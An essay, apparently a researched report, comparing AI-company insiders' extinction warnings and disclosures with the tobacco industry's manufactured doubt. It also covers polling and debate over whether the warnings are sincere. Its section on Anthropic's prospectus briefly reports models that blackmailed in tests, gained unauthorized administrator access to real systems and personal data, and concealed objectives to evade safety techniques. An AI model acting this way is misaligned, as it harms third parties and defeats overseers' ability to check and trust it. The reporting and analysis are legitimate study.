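*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes Amodei's range as the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei's 2025 statement to Axios was vaguer, since things could go really, really badly without everyone dying. It is safer to treat his figures as estimates of catastrophe in a broad sense. Hubinger gave a deadline and specified the death of all humans, making his statement much more precise than that of Amodei, his chief executive.

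Altman and Hassabis both signed the 2023 extinction statement, so they accept that the risk is worth taking seriously, even without putting a number on it. Altman's public position has moved back and forth. The Future of Life Institute (2025) contrasts his 2023 Senate testimony, in which he urged lawmakers to require licences and external audits, with his 2025 testimony, in which he said that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. By July 2026 he was talking about the "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

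OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was blunter than Altman had been in 2025. In a blog post two days before Coxon resigned, he wrote that racing to build AI that improves itself was risky. He favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for all the companies.

LeCun is the best-known industry figure who dismisses the risk, which he puts at effectively zero. Few other senior figures at frontier AI companies seem to have said anything similar, though some may agree and see no reason to say so. Even at Meta, whose leaders did not sign the 2023 statement, the chief scientist and dozens of other employees signed the 2026 letter.

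### What they tell Congress, investors and customers

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, testified to a House committee in 2025 that AI resembling "a country of geniuses in a data center" might be possible by late 2026 or early 2027, and that America had to "get safety right". He also brought up tests in which Anthropic's model Claude had resorted to blackmail.

But he was more reassuring when members asked follow-up questions. When Representative Neal Dunn asked about the blackmail, Clark said safety testing could reduce such risks. Another member asked whether safety conflicted with speed. Clark said that "so far" Anthropic saw no trade-off, and compared safety research to the airbags and seat belts that had helped carmakers sell more cars. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, thezvi credits Clark with many helpful answers but accuses him of "holding back key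 information" and stressing lesser concerns. The criticism seems fair, because in the same year Clark's own chief executive publicly gave a 25 percent chance of things going really, really badly, and the committee would probably have wanted to hear that estimate.

Anthropic was starker in its October 2026 prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. It told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that this concern existed "within our organization". It also warned that its models' capabilities might advance faster than its ability to develop safety measures to match. Anthropic thereby conceded the conflict that Clark had played down, though this doesn't strictly contradict him, since he was describing the situation a year earlier.

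The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is much longer than SpaceX's or Meta's. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words in Anthropic's section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's when it went public.

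The length and alarming language of these risk disclosures aren't very informative on their own. American companies have to disclose the risks to their business, and shareholders can sue if a company leaves out a serious one, so lawyers have good reason to list everything. The warnings also mostly describe what "could" happen, so a company that put the chance of extinction at one in a million could use the same wording as one that put it at one in four.

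The parts of the prospectus about what has already happened are more useful:

- Four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.
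- Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic said that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".
- The models write a large and growing share of the company's code and do more and more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it.

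A company has little reason to invent such facts in a document that investors can sue over.

There is less evidence about what companies tell their customers. Ortutay writes that Anthropic courts businesses by emphasizing how seriously it takes safety, which fits Clark's comparison with airbags. Customers therefore seem to hear about danger mainly as a problem Anthropic handles well. This is a reporter's description of one company's marketing, and OpenAI and Google may sell their products differently.

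### Whether insiders sound calmer in public

Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, even their public estimates could understate how dangerous they think AI is.

Several people offer some support for this. Hubinger replied that "Jacob is correct here", though he may have been endorsing the warning about extinction rather than the remark about the press. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* describes people inside the companies as "increasingly spooked", based on reporters' conversations with dozens of them over months. Hendrycks's description of the 2023 statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders also fits.

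Anthropic's descriptions of its own security incidents also became more serious over time. In July 2026, it attributed three break-ins by Claude models more to operational failures than to misalignment, because someone had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet. In September, after finding a fourth, it focused on the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness. The company may have learned more by then, so the change is weak evidence that it had been holding back.

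Some public statements, however, are alarming. Ortutay reports that Amodei warned in September that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. It seems unlikely that he is saying anything much more alarming in private.

Nobody has published private messages or internal documents that would let readers compare what an executive told colleagues with what that person told the public at the time. Coxon's claim therefore rests on his own experience and the agreement of people who have worked with him. It is probably true of many insiders, given how much Clark and "Pacing the Frontier" left unsaid. But the reported difference between private and public statements is mostly one of emphasis. Insiders' basic belief that AI might kill everyone has been public since at least 2023.

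### How representative the worried insiders are

People who sign letters and resign in protest are a self-selected group. An employee who thinks extinction is a silly idea has no reason to resign over it and would gain little by contradicting worried colleagues on social media. The public record would therefore contain many more warnings than dismissals even if equal numbers of employees held each view.

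Andrew Trask's count, reproduced by thezvi, shows roughly how many employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier" by the evening of its release.

| Company | Share who signed | Signatories | Employees, according to LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | About 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | About 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | About 10,200 |

About 96 percent of these companies' employees had not signed. Some presumably disagreed with the letter, while others hadn't seen it yet, didn't want the attention or, like Soares, thought it too weak. LinkedIn's totals are also rough and include sales and recruitment staff who may have no particular view on AI research. So the share of employees who fear extinction could be higher or lower than 4 percent, especially as signers weren't asked about that.

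Anthropic's employees were about three times as likely to sign the letter as OpenAI's and five times as likely as Google DeepMind's. Anthropic was founded largely because of AI's dangers, so it probably attracts people who already believed in them. Hubinger, Marks and Coxon all worked there, and when they write that "we" or "AI developers" believe AI could kill everyone, they may be generalizing from unusually worried colleagues. Marks claims that concern rises with seniority, which is consistent with the many senior people who signed, but he gave no figures.

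AI company insiders see models before release and know how quickly the next ones are improving, so their testimony is valuable on the pace of progress, the quality of the safeguards and the conduct of their employers. It is less clear that this access helps them estimate the chance of extinction. That chance depends on how a future superintelligence would behave and whether anyone could stop it, and Hubinger, like outsiders, has no superintelligence to examine.

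An anonymous survey of a random sample of staff at each company would reveal much more than another letter if it asked separately about extinction, disempowerment and whether safeguards are adequate. The companies have the staff lists and could let an independent pollster run the survey.

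## What tobacco companies knew, said and did

Leaks and lawsuits made tobacco companies' internal documents public, so outsiders can compare what the companies said in private with what they said in public. *A thematic analysis of tobacco industry responses to the Scottish Government's consultation* puts the public archive at 14 million documents. Outsiders can't yet make the same comparison for AI executives.

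### The Plaza Hotel meeting and the "Frank Statement"

In 1954, 47 percent of American adults smoked, according to *Smoking, Public Policy, and Public Opinion*, and the federal government placed no serious restrictions on cigarette advertising. But the evidence against cigarettes was growing. In 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, and Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, had separately found that people with lung cancer were much more likely than other patients to be heavy smokers. In 1953, Wynder and Graham's team reported that painting cigarette tar on the backs of mice gave many of them tumours.

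In mid-December 1953, the chief executives of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. According to PBS's *A Council of War*, they feared for the existence of their industry. They turned to the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, which wrote in a memo on 24 December that the industry faced "a serious problem of public relations".

The historian Allan Brandt told Bully Pulpit that tobacco executives wondered whether to attack the science, disregard it or go after the scientists. Tobacco Tactics' *Hill & Knowlton* reports that John Hill, the firm's president, told them the public would see a denial as self-interested. He advised them instead to demand more science and promote the idea of a major scientific controversy.

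The companies followed this advice in "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement that ran in more than 400 newspapers on 4 January 1954. They wrote that people's health was "paramount to every other consideration" in their business and that they believed their products were not harmful. PR Watch's *How Hill & Knowlton Pioneered Unsound Science* quotes their statement that they "always have and always will cooperate closely" with those who protect public health. They also promised to fund research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

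At least one company already had reason to doubt its own reassurance. In February 1953, Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the published research for the company and concluded that the clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. His review doesn't prove that the executives agreed with him. In January 1954 a charitable reader could still have taken the Frank Statement for wishful thinking, but that became much harder to believe over the next ten years.

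### What the research committee studied

The committee funded legitimate scientific research on subjects such as how cancer develops, but it mostly avoided the question of whether cigarettes caused cancer. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* quotes a 1963 paper in which the industry's lawyers, at Covington & Burling, described most of this research as "not designed to specifically test the anti-cigarette theory".

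Hill & Knowlton ran the committee and also produced publicity for the industry. According to a history quoted in *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, the firm's newsletter carried items such as "Lung Cancer Found in Non-Smoking Nuns", and the firm helped authors write books with titles like *Smoke Without Fear*. The item about the nuns may well have been accurate, since some people who never smoke get lung cancer, but this is not evidence that smoking is safe.

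### What the industry's own people believed

In 1958, three scientists from British tobacco companies toured the United States and Canada and talked to researchers inside and outside the industry. They reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. Their report is the closest thing to a survey of informed opinion around the industry at that time, though they chose whom to meet.

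In 1961, a consultant to Liggett & Myers wrote that cigarette tobacco contained substances that caused cancer, promoted cancer or were poisonous. In July 1963, Addison Yeaman, the top lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote to colleagues that nicotine was addictive and that the company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug. Six months later, the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking concluded that cigarettes caused lung cancer in men. After the report, the companies still did not tell the public that nicotine was addictive.

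Two later memos describe the strategy. An executive at Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product" and called it the best way to compete with the facts the public had already heard. In 1972, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, praised nearly 20 years of creating doubt about the health charge "without actually denying it". He thought the strategy had worked well in court, in politics and with the public, but that it could only gain time.

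Lawyers and historians picked these memos out of millions of pages because they are damning. A handful of quotations could misrepresent a large industry, and some employees probably doubted that cigarettes killed people. The memos are most convincing alongside the companies' actions. The companies funded research that avoided the main question, then told the public that the question was still open.

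### How manufactured doubt worked

Manufactured doubt is an industry's deliberate effort to make settled or mounting evidence of harm look uncertain. A company that denies the evidence has to win the argument. A company that calls for more research only has to keep the argument going, and it can sell its product in the meantime. For tobacco, the process went roughly like this:

1. The companies said they took the health question seriously and called for research, which made them look responsible.
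2. They paid for research, but mostly on other questions, so they could point to years of work that had not shown cigarettes to be guilty.
3. They publicized scientists who disagreed with the majority. The great statistician Ronald Fisher, for example, suggested that the same genes might make people both smoke and get cancer.
4. They demanded a kind of proof that nobody could supply. No one could ethically assign people at random to smoke for 30 years, so the industry could always dismiss the evidence as merely statistical.
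5. They cited the resulting "controversy" to smokers, journalists, lawmakers and juries as a reason to wait.

Some of these steps look like ordinary science. Fisher's suggestion was reasonable in the 1950s, and researchers had to rule it out. An outsider who read only a company's public statements would have struggled to tell honest caution from strategy. The internal papers matter because they show that the companies' own people had largely stopped doubting that smoking caused cancer.

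Doubt also slowed governments. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was assessing the dangers of secondhand smoke, Philip Morris pursued what it called a "sand in the gears" strategy, with help from Thomas Bliley, a Republican congressman from Virginia. Landman and Glantz report that this delayed the assessment by two and a half years, until December 1992. In Britain, the companies preferred voluntary agreements. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a 1989 planning document for a major British company shows that the industry knew these agreements were ineffective and used them to prevent binding rules and gain access to ministers.

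Other industries have behaved similarly. *The science of spin* compares tobacco with the coal industry, the sugar industry, the pesticide maker Syngenta and a group of scientists who disputed climate change in the 1980s. Because the researchers chose cases that were already well documented, the comparison can show which tactics doubt campaigns share but not how often hazardous industries use them.

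### Whistleblowers, testimony and the courts

The industry kept most of its papers secret for 40 years. In early 1993, Lowell Bergman, a producer for the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, met Jeffrey Wigand, Brown & Williamson's former chief scientist. Glantz (2025) recalls in *This is not the first time a sale of CBS caused problems* that Bergman first wanted help with secret Philip Morris documents, which someone sent him anonymously later that year. Wigand eventually agreed to talk on camera about what his old employer knew.

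Wigand had signed a confidentiality agreement, and in 1995 CBS, whose owners were selling the network, held back the interview for fear of a lawsuit. It broadcast the full interview in February 1996, after The Wall Street Journal published his testimony from a court case. OpenAI's exit agreements put similar but milder pressure to stay quiet on departing employees, whose shares were at risk if they refused to sign.

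On 14 April 1994, the chief executives of the seven largest American tobacco companies testified under oath to a House subcommittee chaired by Henry Waxman. Each said he believed that nicotine was not addictive. Andrew Tisch of Lorillard also stood by an earlier statement that he didn't believe smoking caused cancer. In a 1990 Gallup poll, 94 percent of Americans had said that it did. By 1994, the executives misled very few people about cancer, but their companies had lawsuits to defend.

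A month later, Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received a box of about 4,000 pages of Brown & Williamson papers from someone who signed as "Mr. Butts". Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for the company, had copied them. Glantz and his colleagues published their analysis in 1995. It showed that Yeaman had called nicotine addictive 31 years before the executives testified. The Justice Department investigated the executives for perjury but never charged them. They had sworn only to what they believed, so prosecutors would have had to prove that they believed otherwise.

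The lawsuits brought out far more documents than the leaks. Minnesota forced the companies to hand over millions of pages before settling in May 1998. That November, 46 other states signed the Master Settlement Agreement, under which the largest companies promised to pay them $206 billion (Blizzard, *U.S. Smoking Habits Have Come a Long Way, Baby*). The companies also had to put their documents on public websites. According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, the agreement dissolved three industry research bodies, including the Council for Tobacco Research, the name the companies had given their committee in 1964.

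In August 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the major companies had broken federal racketeering law by conspiring for about 50 years to deceive the public about disease, addiction, secondhand smoke and "light" cigarettes. She described the research committee as "a sophisticated public relations vehicle". Her ruling is stronger evidence than any collection of quotations, because the companies could put the memos in context and call their own witnesses during the nine-month trial. She ordered them to publish corrections and barred them from re-creating the old research bodies.

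### What the public believed about smoking

In January 1954, the month of the Frank Statement, Gallup first asked Americans whether smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. *North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking* (Duch, Tedin and Williams, 2018) collects the results.

| Gallup poll | Smoking is one of the causes of lung cancer | It is not |
|---|---|---|
| January 1954 | 39% | 29% |
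| June–July 1957 | 50% | 24% |
| July 1958 | 44% | 30% |
| May 1960 | 50% | 28% |
| June 1962 | 47% | 24% |
| July 1963 | 53% | 22% |
| March 1964 | 62% | 17% |
| July 1969 | 67% | 12% |
| April 1972 | 71% | 13% |
| August 1977 | 81% | 11% |
| July 1990 | 94% | 3% |
| September 1999 | 92% | 6% |

Blizzard's account for Gallup gives slightly different figures for some years, such as 41 percent for 1954, but the trend is the same.

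In January 1954, 82 percent of Americans had recently heard or read that smoking might cause lung cancer. By June this had risen to 90 percent, but the share who believed the claim stayed at 39 percent. Three years later, 77 percent had heard of a single American Cancer Society report on smoking, a result George Gallup called "a phenomenal figure in polling annals".

Many people also accepted that smoking was harmful without accepting that it could kill them. In January 1954, 70 percent called it harmful, but only 39 percent blamed it for lung cancer. Gallup notes that people then meant something less serious by "harmful" than they do now. Polls that ask about harm from AI have a similar problem, because "harm" can mean something less serious than extinction.

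It took until 1977 for four in five Americans to accept the link, 27 years after the studies of 1950 and 13 years after the Surgeon General's report of January 1964. The 13-year figure is a fairer measure of how far the public lagged behind the science, because a careful reader in 1950 could still have wanted more evidence.

Doctors were also slow to accept that smoking was a major cause of lung cancer, which makes the public's hesitation more understandable. The historian Robert Proctor cites a 1960 American Cancer Society poll in which only about a third of American doctors agreed that it was, and more than four in ten smoked regularly. The industry's research committee had tried to influence doctors in 1954 by mailing more than 170,000 of them a booklet of quotations from sceptical scientists.

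It is much harder to say how much of the lag the industry caused. The gap between hearing and believing already existed when the campaign had barely started, so the industry can't have created it. At most, it could have kept the gap from closing by telling the public to wait for a verdict, and the polls are consistent with that. Belief reached 50 percent in the summer of 1957, fell to 44 percent a year later and was still 47 percent in 1962, although the evidence kept getting stronger. It was 53 percent in July 1963 and jumped to 62 percent by March 1964, two months after the Surgeon General's report.

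But other factors would probably have produced similar poll results anyway. Nearly half of adults smoked, and few people want to hear that a habit they enjoy and can't easily stop is killing them. The fall after 1957 could simply be the effect of news coverage fading, as may have happened with fear of AI between 2023 and 2024. Many people might have waited for the government's view even if no one had encouraged them to.

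To separate these explanations, researchers would need a similar country where the industry hadn't campaigned. Belief in Canada rose no faster than in the United States, from 38 percent in 1954 to 54 percent in 1963 and 58 percent in 1971, but Canada can't serve as that comparison because Canadians saw much of the same media. The record proves that the companies tried to keep people unsure and makes it likely that they succeeded to some extent, but nobody can say whether they delayed public belief by two years or by fifteen. The delay to the EPA's assessment is much easier to estimate.

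### The comparison with AI as an argument

In a *60 Minutes* interview in November 2025, Amodei said that AI companies had to talk about the dangers of their technology, or they could end up like the cigarette or opioid companies, which knew there were dangers and didn't talk about them. He presumably thought Anthropic was avoiding this. By September 2026 he was harsher. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes him as saying of AI's risks, "For too long the industry lied".

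The closest parallel to Amodei's statement in tobacco's history is probably one by Bennett LeBow, who controlled Liggett, the smallest of the major American cigarette companies. In 1997 he conceded that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, as part of a deal to settle lawsuits that could have bankrupted his company. No lawsuit forced Amodei to speak, though he was also criticizing an industry made up largely of his competitors.

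Outside critics such as Guest have made similar comparisons. In 2021, the researchers Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's.

People who make the comparison rarely spell it out. As an argument, it has four premises:

1. Insiders believe that the product carries a grave hazard.
2. The companies tell the public less than insiders believe.
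3. The companies shape research and law to delay control of the product.
4. The hazards of tobacco and AI are similar enough for the lessons of one to apply to the other.

The conclusion is that the remedies governments and courts used on tobacco would suit AI.

Evidence about what AI insiders believe is unusually public. Hubinger published his estimate of the chance of extinction under his own name while still working at Anthropic, whereas nobody at a cigarette company in 1963 was publishing anything like Yeaman's memo. But the tobacco companies' scientists had concluded from death statistics and animal experiments that a product already on sale was killing people, so it makes sense to say that tobacco executives knew. AI insiders are forecasting what later systems might do, and it isn't clear how many of their colleagues agree, so "fear" describes their beliefs better than "know".

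It is harder to establish that AI companies tell the public less about the risk than insiders believe. The heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement about extinction in 2023, and Anthropic told investors that AI might pose existential risks, whereas tobacco companies publicly denied the dangers of smoking for decades. AI companies could more plausibly be guilty of selective disclosure, which means publishing some of what they know about a hazard and withholding the rest. The employees who signed the 2024 letter accused them of roughly this, and Clark's reassuring answers to Congress may be an example.

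By June 1954, nine in ten Americans had heard that cigarettes might cause cancer, but tobacco companies still deceived people by giving them reasons not to believe it. Polls showing that most Americans have heard AI could be catastrophic are therefore a weak defence for AI companies accused of deceiving the public. To show that AI companies were practising the same kind of deception, critics would need evidence that they were encouraging doubts they didn't share.

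No such evidence against AI companies has come out so far. That counts in their favor, but less than it might seem, because in 1960 outsiders had very little evidence of this kind against tobacco companies either. The damning memos came out 30 years later, through leaks and court orders. So the lack of documents doesn't show that AI companies are guilty or that they are innocent.

The charge that a company delayed controls on its product depends on why it acted as well as what it did. Every large industry funds research and lobbies, and a company can oppose a bill because the bill is bad. Critics of the tobacco companies could show that lawyers knew the research avoided the main question, and that executives favoured voluntary agreements they knew were ineffective. Supporting regulation wouldn't clear a company of the charge, since Philip Morris later backed federal regulation of cigarettes.

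The conclusion depends most on whether the hazards are similar. Someone could accept the rest of the argument and still doubt that AI needs the same remedies, because a remedy has to fit the danger as well as the company. A warning label helps smokers because they can decide to quit, but a label on an AI product wouldn't protect people who never use AI and would still die if it caused human extinction.

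The conclusion also assumes that the remedies worked on tobacco, but some worked much better than others. Between 1954 and 1972, the share of Americans who blamed smoking for lung cancer rose from 39 to 71 percent. Blizzard reports that the share who smoked stayed between 40 and 45 percent over the same period. It then fell from 43 percent in 1972 to an average of 28 percent in 1989, after cigarette advertising had ended on radio and television and as governments began to restrict smoking in public places. Blizzard suggests that these restrictions may have done more than public education. If so, making AI companies admit what they fear would copy only a small part of what worked on tobacco.

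## Whether the companies' warnings are sincere or self-serving

Tobacco executives denied for decades that their product killed people, while several AI executives volunteer that theirs might. Precedents for such warnings are hard to find. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) points out that even the nuclear industry always played down the danger of its reactors.

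The executives may simply believe what they say. Critics suggest that they want to advertise how powerful AI is, distract people from the harm it already does, or achieve regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it to serve its own interests, for example by shutting out competitors. These explanations lead to different predictions, but several could be true of the same executive, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the others.

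| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Executives voiced the fear before they had anything to sell, and people with nothing to gain share it |
| Advertising | Companies that profit from excitement about AI talk up the danger |
| Distraction | Talk of extinction makes people or governments less concerned about present harms |
| Shutting out rivals | Companies seek rules that weaker competitors can't afford, and those competitors object |

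### The critics' case

The companies' warnings could work as advertising even if they are sincere. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilization. A customer may conclude that such a machine can also handle office email. Serazio thinks the warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not".

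He is probably right about that effect, but a sincere warning would have it too, so it is weak evidence of motive. His research also suggests that companies don't expect talk of extinction to sell AI to ordinary customers. He studied more than 70 AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. If the warnings are a sales pitch, they are more likely aimed at investors.

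Cal Newport, a computer scientist, calls the companies' warnings "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford publishing a slick report that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He thinks the AI companies' position is equally absurd. He argues that if they believe their warnings, they should stop building and try to stop everyone else, and that otherwise they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

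Kayser-Bril, who works for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, argues that the warnings are a distraction. Tobacco companies responded to unwelcome evidence by asking for more research, and he thinks AI companies respond by filling the debate with talk of future dangers. He notes that official papers on AI risk from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 didn't mention societal collapse. By September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the extinction statement. Seconds later she praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed, and within months she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

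This sequence is suggestive, but the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is another obvious explanation for the change in official language. Officials who had just seen what it could do had a new reason to think about larger dangers. It is also unclear why fear of extinction would make anyone want a weaker law. Kayser-Bril's better evidence is that Musk and other executives called for a moratorium in March 2023, but none of them observed it. Musk founded a new AI company, xAI, that same year.

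Geoff Mulgan's *The AI distraction machine* (2026) describes a broader strategy of seven moves by technology companies. One move, "amplify", is to issue vague statements about existential risk every few years. Mulgan argues that while the media discuss the end of humanity, journalists and politicians neglect facial recognition, targeted advertising and copyright. In another move, "feint", executives call for regulation in public and lobby against it in private.

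Researchers can check for a feint by comparing speeches with lobbying records. It is harder to show that companies amplify the risk as a strategy. Mulgan's main example is a 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico, which took place before OpenAI existed and included academics such as Stuart Russell. He also reports that Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta each employ nearly 90 federal lobbyists. Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 extinction statement, so a company can evidently lobby heavily without warning that its product could cause human extinction.

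Other critics accept that the fear is sincere but deny that it counts as evidence. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) writes that the warnings aren't "just marketing hype" and that the people giving them believe them. But he describes AI safety researchers as ideologues in one close-knit movement who have talked each other into extreme conclusions. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI.

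Ball's later article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, blames journalists for deferring to people who warn of extinction. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a chance of extinction above 10 percent was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied only, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks technology companies have spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose work ordinary people can't understand, and that the companies now seem to believe it themselves.

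Karpf and Ball have a point that the number of worried insiders is not strong evidence. Agreement among a hundred friends and colleagues who have persuaded one another is much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people who reached the same view separately. But this doesn't show that the insiders are wrong.

### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other concerns

Some people who don't suspect a corporate plot also worry that talk of extinction distracts from AI's more immediate harms. Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, reports this view from Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school. *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, which Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas wrote with Richards and Lajoie, warns that focusing on extinction may prevent people from dealing with the disruption AI causes today.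 His article is some evidence against the idea that Google wants the public to dwell on extinction, though he may have been speaking only for himself.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They ran the first on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second on 21 May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third on 13 June with 4,800 Americans. All participants came from Prolific, the opt-in panel that Rethink Priorities used.

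Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how significant each would be if it happened.

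| How extinction headlines changed the average rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the ratings for immediate harm should have fallen. Five of the six rose, although most of the rises were small enough to be due to chance. The other fell by 0.42 points in the second study. Hoes and Gilardi corrected for having tested dozens of hypotheses, since that many tests will produce some striking results by luck. After the correction, the fall narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, and it disappeared when they repeated the question with more people.

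The participants were also more worried about immediate harms than existential harm to begin with. They rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms and more likely to do so, but they thought the two would have about the same impact. This is odd, because anyone who took extinction literally should have rated it far worse than biased software. The participants may have been expressing general unease instead of comparing the outcomes carefully.

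These experiments are strong evidence against the claim that a few frightening headlines make people stop caring about bias or misinformation, but they can't show what years of such coverage do. The participants could also rate every danger as highly as they liked, whereas newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Kayser-Bril's version of the distraction claim is about those things, so the experiments don't refute it.

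### Who else is worried, and since when

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) rejects all the self-interested explanations and argues that experts outside the companies are just as concerned as those inside. He cites AI Impacts' 2024 survey, whose respondents were mostly academics. Over half gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 72 percent wanted safety research to get more priority. Brauner and Chan (2023), two researchers who signed the 2023 extinction statement, also point out that most of its signatories were academics who didn't work for industry.

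"Just as concerned" overstates this evidence, because the survey didn't compare company staff with everyone else. Alexander also counts Hinton among the unaffiliated experts, although Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak more freely. The argument doesn't depend on the two groups being equally worried, though. If a large share of academics with no financial stake in AI consider catastrophe a serious possibility, a commercial motive isn't needed to explain why an executive says the same. Financial interests can also encourage scepticism. Yann LeCun, the most famous sceptic, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

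People who give up money to issue a warning are especially likely to mean it. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity, and Coxon left Anthropic before his shares had vested. Karpf replies that Coxon will probably soon have another well-paid job in AI safety. Such a job would reduce his sacrifice but wouldn't make leaving profitable. Neither resignation is much evidence of whether the executives are sincere, because they have kept their jobs and shares.

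The evidence about Amodei's sincerity comes mainly from his past. In October 2013 he joined Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early campaigner on AI risk, and others in a 62-page debate about strategy. OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist yet, and Amodei did not work in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped they could cooperate instead. According to Alexander, Amodei also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that AI labs form a coalition. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, the company's president, kept asking how they would raise more money and win.

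Amodei's proposal of September 2026, that the leading companies slow down together, is close to what he wanted nine years earlier. He therefore can't have invented the fear to promote Anthropic's share sale, although he could have noticed that it helps the sale.

Altman's sincerity is harder to judge. In February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By November 2023 he was saying he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and his September 2024 essay on the future of AI didn't mention extinction. If such warnings were good advertising, he should have given them more often as OpenAI sought more investment. But they could have helped a young nonprofit attract donors and idealistic researchers, then become a nuisance once it had customers and regulators to reassure. His record fits that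 self-serving explanation about as well as it fits an honest change of mind.

The advertising explanation is harder to reconcile with what other technology executives have said. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every AI developer and profits from excitement about AI, yet its chief executive, Jensen Huang, compared the technology to a microwave oven in 2023. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said that year that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI with human-level abilities. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he chose "more hysterical".

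Zuckerberg had reportedly asked Musk two years earlier to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. An executive would make that request if he expected talk of extinction to bring regulation rather than prevent it.

Perhaps only start-ups need a dramatic story to attract investors, since the largest companies can pay for AI out of other profits. Demis Hassabis signed the extinction statement as head of a laboratory that Google owns, even though he had no need to impress outside investors. The warnings have also worked against the companies. After Coxon's resignation, Newport welcomed Gary Marcus's call to boycott Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products and suggested that Congress might act next.

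### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

Alexander says regulatory capture is the most popular cynical explanation for the companies' warnings. The tobacco industry has a well-documented example, in which the largest cigarette company eventually campaigned for regulation of its own product.

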